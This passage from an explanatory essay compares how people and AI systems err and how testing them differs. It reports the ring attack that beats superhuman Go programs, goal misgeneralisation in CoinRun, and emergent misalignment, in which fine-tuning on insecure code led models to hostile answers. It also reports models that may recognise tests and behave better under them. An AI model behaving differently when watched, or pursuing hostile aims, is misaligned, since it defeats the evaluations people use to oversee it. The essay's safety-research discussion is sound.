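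Common training has a similar effect. Doctors who learned from the same textbook may share its mistakes, so a patient who wants an independent second opinion may do better with a doctor from another speciality than with a colleague of the first doctor. People also copy one another. Spiro cites research showing that merely seeing other people's predictions can make a group's opinions more alike and its combined estimate worse, which is why some committees ask members to write down their views before the discussion starts.

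If many people consult the same few chatbots, their errors could also become more alike. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what an LLM would have predicted, but no more than would be expected from people learning more about the likely outcome. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and people with less experience may be more willing to accept a chatbot's answer.

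## Which differences matter for judging safe generalisation

Nobody can test a person or a machine in every situation they will meet, so testers try some situations and infer how the candidate will behave in the others. Driving examiners, medical schools and AI companies all rely on this inference, but it needs more support when the candidate is a machine.

### What a driving test takes for granted

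A British driving test includes about 40 minutes on the road, which is a small sample of someone's driving. A driver who averaged three serious mistakes every 40 minutes would still get through one test in 20 without making any.

A driving test works because the examiner already knows a lot about people. Few candidates meet a child chasing a ball into the road during the test, but nearly all of them can recognise a child, know that one may follow a ball, and strongly want to avoid hitting anyone. The examiner only has to check what varies between candidates, such as steering, use of the mirrors and knowledge of road signs. A machine could steer perfectly but fail to recognise a child, expect one to follow a ball, or try to avoid hitting people, so someone has to check for each of these separately.

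*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about exams. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out the usual misunderstandings. The same questions are a valid test of an LLM only if it can misunderstand the concept in the same ways people do.

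The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met the researchers' requirements. For instance, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

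Those models are old, and the failure rates have probably fallen. The comparison with people also assumes that anyone who can define a concept can use it, which teachers may doubt. The argument about exams doesn't depend on either point. Before relying on a medical exam to test LLMs, a hospital would need evidence that LLMs with high scores also do well with real patients' records.

An exam is also a fair test only if the candidate hasn't seen the questions. Ilievski and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones, apparently because the earlier tests had leaked into its training data. They also argue that people form abstract concepts that they can recombine in new situations, while systems that learn statistical patterns do badly on tasks too far from their training. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar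 games count against a strong version of that claim, but they don't show how different a task can be from a model's training before the model fails.

### How people extrapolate from a model's answers

People who use an LLM see it answer a few questions and then decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these judgements in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

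For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry made people doubt the LLM's knowledge of metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy didn't change their view of its arithmetic. Wrong answers generally changed people's minds more often than right ones.

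It is reasonable to expect a person who solves one problem to solve a related one, but this expectation sometimes failed for an LLM. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could do some basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which positions three football players had swapped, then failed on an almost identical problem.

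A more capable model can therefore do worse in use. Suppose one program can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve an advanced calculus problem may trust it with elementary ones too, and if she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong. She would give the first program only arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

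Vafa and his co-authors scored eight models on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' answers. When trusting a wrong answer was as bad as distrusting a right one, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. For a cautious user who relies on a model only when she is at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

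The reversal appears in their data but is tiny. At the 99% setting, the score is close to the average doubt people had about the questions a model got wrong. All eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, so people were overconfident about weak and strong models alike, giving each a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it got wrong. The study used models from 2023 and showed people only one answer at a time. People who have used chatbots for years may judge them better.

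### What a clean test record shows

Formal tests can use far more cases than any user will try. Suppose a system handles 10,000 independent test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p) to the power 10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

A system with a failure rate above 0.03% would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so statisticians call 0.03% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any large number of clean trials, dividing three by that number approximates the bound.

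The bound applies only if real cases resemble the test cases. Suppose the system always fails in one situation, such as a school bus stopped at a crossroads, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test cases but 1 in 1,000 real ones. The chance that it never comes up in 10,000 test cases is 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 90%. The system will therefore probably pass every test and then fail in 0.1% of real cases, or 1,000 times a day if it is used a million times a day. That failure rate is more than three times the upper bound.

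The bound was correct for the test's mix of cases, on which the system fails only 0.001% of the time. The mistake was applying it to a different mix. To have a 95% chance of meeting the bad situation at least once, testers would need about 300,000 cases from the test's mix but only about 3,000 from real use. Recording what happens in real use can therefore be far more useful than running a longer version of the same test.

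### A gap in a superhuman skill

Even a highly skilled system can still fail in some situations, and testers usually don't know which ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training a program solely to beat KataGo, another program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. The new program learned to let KataGo form a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring while KataGo failed to detect the threat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned this method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

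The opponent program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, yet it was not good at Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat opponents of this kind. An amateur can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation.

The fault has been hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) judged a repair by whether it withstood newly trained opponents. KataGo's developer had started a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings, and KataGo learned to beat the original opponent. But a retrained opponent, which used a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. Another opponent used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and beat the December 2023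 version 91% of the time when KataGo searched less deeply.

Next, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo over nine rounds, in which an opponent looked for new attacks and KataGo then practised against them. The final version could beat all the opponents it had practised against, but a new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, still won 81% of games against it at a moderate search depth. A program built on a transformer instead of a convolutional network had the same weakness. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays itself may never face this kind of attack.

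Ordinary games would not have revealed the gap, because good players don't normally play that way. Such hidden gaps matter most in systems that people try to exploit, such as bank software that fraudsters search for payments it wrongly approves. They matter less in a program that sorts apples, which nobody is trying to confuse. The repairs stopped the known attacks and made some of the new ones less reliable. But stopping an old attack was poor evidence that the system could stop a slightly different one, so testers should look for new attacks after every repair.

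### The right skill with the wrong goal

KataGo's blunders were failures of skill. A system can also keep its skill in a new situation but use it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

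Scores on the training levels could not have revealed the problem, because "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward on every level. Running right was apparently easier to learn. In another game, the network learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The researchers had never indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so it is debatable whether this was a mistake.

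A network that broke down in new levels would be useless but fairly harmless. One that stays competent can do more damage, because it can overcome obstacles on its way to the wrong result. "Goal" here only describes behaviour. The networks were small and trained on a single game, so the experiments don't show how often LLMs competently pursue the wrong result.

Once the researchers knew what to vary, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to find it anywhere. The levels had already differed in layout and obstacles, but that variety hadn't helped. As with shortcuts in image recognition, someone first has to think of what the network is likely to learn in place of the intended goal, then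 include cases in both training and testing where the two differ.

### Narrow training, broad changes

Further training on one task can also change how a model behaves on others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code most of the time. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

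Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for a security class. The researchers therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. An employer who taught a programmer to skip security checks would expect sloppier software, but wouldn't expect the programmer to start threatening people.

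The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that the 20% came from eight questions chosen for their interesting results, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) also found that the effect varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where the effect will appear.

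Researchers disagree about how easy this effect is to prevent. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found it, they could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues saw no such easy solution in the 32-billion-weight model they followed through training. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a model as safe when its answers were not significantly worse than those of a model trained on secure code, so a model they counted as safe may still have changed slightly or in rare cases.

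The cause is also unsettled. One explanation is that the model treats the flawed code as evidence about what kind of character is writing it, and answers everything as that character would. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment on one model. Blocking a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding the pattern to the original model produced such answers without fine-tuning. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the competing explanations are based on different models and data, so nobody has properly tested them against one another. Training on insecure code also leads more to attempts at control, while training on bad advice leads more to harmful recommendations.

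Inspecting the training data may not reveal the danger. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by learning from lists of numbers that a misaligned model wrote, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A company that fine-tunes a model to handle invoices should therefore test it on much more than invoices. The tests should include ordinary questions in the format of the training data, because Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when the format was similar to that of the training data.

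### When a model recognises the test

People may drive more carefully during a driving test than they do a month later. An LLM that can tell when someone is testing it could likewise behave better in tests than in real use, and more of the same testing wouldn't reveal the difference. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, and a larger sample will only make them more confident in that figure.

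Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that six open models recognise when they are being tested (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*). They used a measure of the models' internal activity to distinguish test questions from ordinary users' messages. Given one of each, the measure would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. This is modest evidence, because the figures come from the most favourable layer and the test questions may simply have been unusual in style.

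At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it was aware of being tested, and what a model wrote had little connection with the internal signal for the same question. A model's answers and written reasoning are therefore an unreliable guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that leading models very rarely mention being tested, but that they probably sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

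Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which doing so had little effect on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that recognising a test, acting on it and controlling that response are separate abilities, so a model can have one without the others.

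Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Testers can make their tests more like ordinary use, for example by replaying real users' requests, and can compare the results with the model's behaviour after release. Employers similarly fit vans with speed recorders to monitor how their drivers behave on the job.

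### What each difference changes

Because some errors are random, testers need to run a system repeatedly. An agent that deletes a customer's files in one run out of 200 will pass a single trial 99.5% of the time, and testers need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the deletion at least once. An average score would hardly show the failure, so they should also examine the worst runs. Error-incoherence, the share of error that is random, indicates how much the extra runs can reveal.

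Repeating the same tests does little to uncover systematic error, so testers need varied cases. If 10,000 trials consist of 100 situations tried 100 times each, they count as only 100 trials for detecting a fault that always appears in the same situations. The upper bound on the share of situations with such a fault is then about 3%, not 0.03%. The variety must also be of the right kind, as the CoinRun levels showed.

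Because copies share their faults and different models often have correlated errors, a second model is a weak check on the first. A better check uses different evidence or a different method. For example, a warehouse could weigh a parcel to check a model's count of its contents. A company can also limit the damage from a shared fault by updating a few cars first and waiting before it updates the rest.

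The amount of data a system needs matters most where dangerous cases are rare. A motorway driver may never have seen a car coming the wrong way, but she can work out what to do from a sentence in a handbook. An LLM can often use a written warning too. A driving network that learns only from recordings may need many examples of an event that its makers have rarely recorded. Engineers can stage or simulate more examples, but training KataGo on the ring positions people had thought of didn't fully protect it from variations.

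Embodiment matters little in testing a chatbot, which receives text both in tests and in use. It matters for robots and cars, because much of their testing takes place in simulation. Ilievski and colleagues warn that simulated environments often differ from the real world. If the simulator makes wet roads less slippery than they are, a clean record over a million simulated journeys is weak evidence that a car brakes safely in the rain, because every journey contains the same error. Tests with real vehicles are needed to check the simulator as well as the car.

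Because digital systems can be copied exactly, testers can put the model that a company will release into the same emergency 1,000 times, then change one detail and try again, without memory of earlier attempts affecting the result. After an accident, they can rerun the software on the recorded data. Neither is possible with a nurse, so in this respect a machine can be much easier to judge than a person.

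Test results apply only to the system as it was when tested. Fine-tuning, a new harness or a change in how the software predicts traffic can alter its behaviour, as Waymo's August release did. An assistant that saves notes about its users also changes, even though its weights stay the same. The company then needs to repeat the tests whose results the change could affect, but emergent misalignment makes it hard to know in advance which tests those are.

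Energy use is almost useless for predicting whether a system will behave safely, but it adds to the cost of testing agents. At 150 Wh per coding task, the 300,000 tests needed to find the bad situation in the earlier example would use 45 MWh. More people can also use a system if it is cheap to run. A failure rate of 0.03% may be acceptable in a tool used 1,000 times a year, but it means 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

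### Should machines make human mistakes?

An article from the United Nations University describes two ways to deal with unfamiliar machine errors. Engineers could make AI systems' mistakes more like human ones, so that existing safeguards catch them, or they could build new checks for AI, such as asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers.

Human-like errors in LLMs would be easier to guard against, because we already know how people go wrong. That is why hospitals mark the part of the body that needs surgery and accountants enter each sum twice. Exams designed for people would be a better guide to an LLM that misunderstood things as people do. Users would also have a better idea of when to trust it, because people's expectations, as measured by Vafa and his co-authors, fit human abilities better than LLM abilities.

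However, human errors are dangerous too. Drivers fall asleep, and tired doctors misread charts. A machine that imitated these failings would lose some of its benefit. A nearly perfect machine also can't share people's pattern of errors, so a developer who aimed for that pattern would eventually have to add mistakes.

People and machines can also check each other better when they make different errors. Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 10% of tumours. If they miss the same ones, using both still misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated and the hospital investigates whenever either reports a tumour, only 1% are missed. But this also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a tumour in 10% of healthy patients, and those errors are unrelated too, 19% of healthy patients will need further tests.

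This benefit may be lost when one person has to decide which of two conflicting answers is right. Ilievski and colleagues cite evidence that in many fields, teams of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone. A doctor may overrule an AI program when it is right and accept its answer when it is wrong. Different errors help only if the doctor has some way to tell which answer is right, such as a further scan or a record of where the program usually fails.

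Developers would do better to aim for errors that people can predict and detect, whether or not a person would make them. A smoke alarm goes off when someone burns toast, an error no person in the kitchen would make, but people learn to expect it and know how to check. Developers could measure how predictable an AI system's errors are by extending Vafa's method. They would show people a sample of the system's answers, including mistakes, ask where it will fail next, and compare the predictions with its actual failures.
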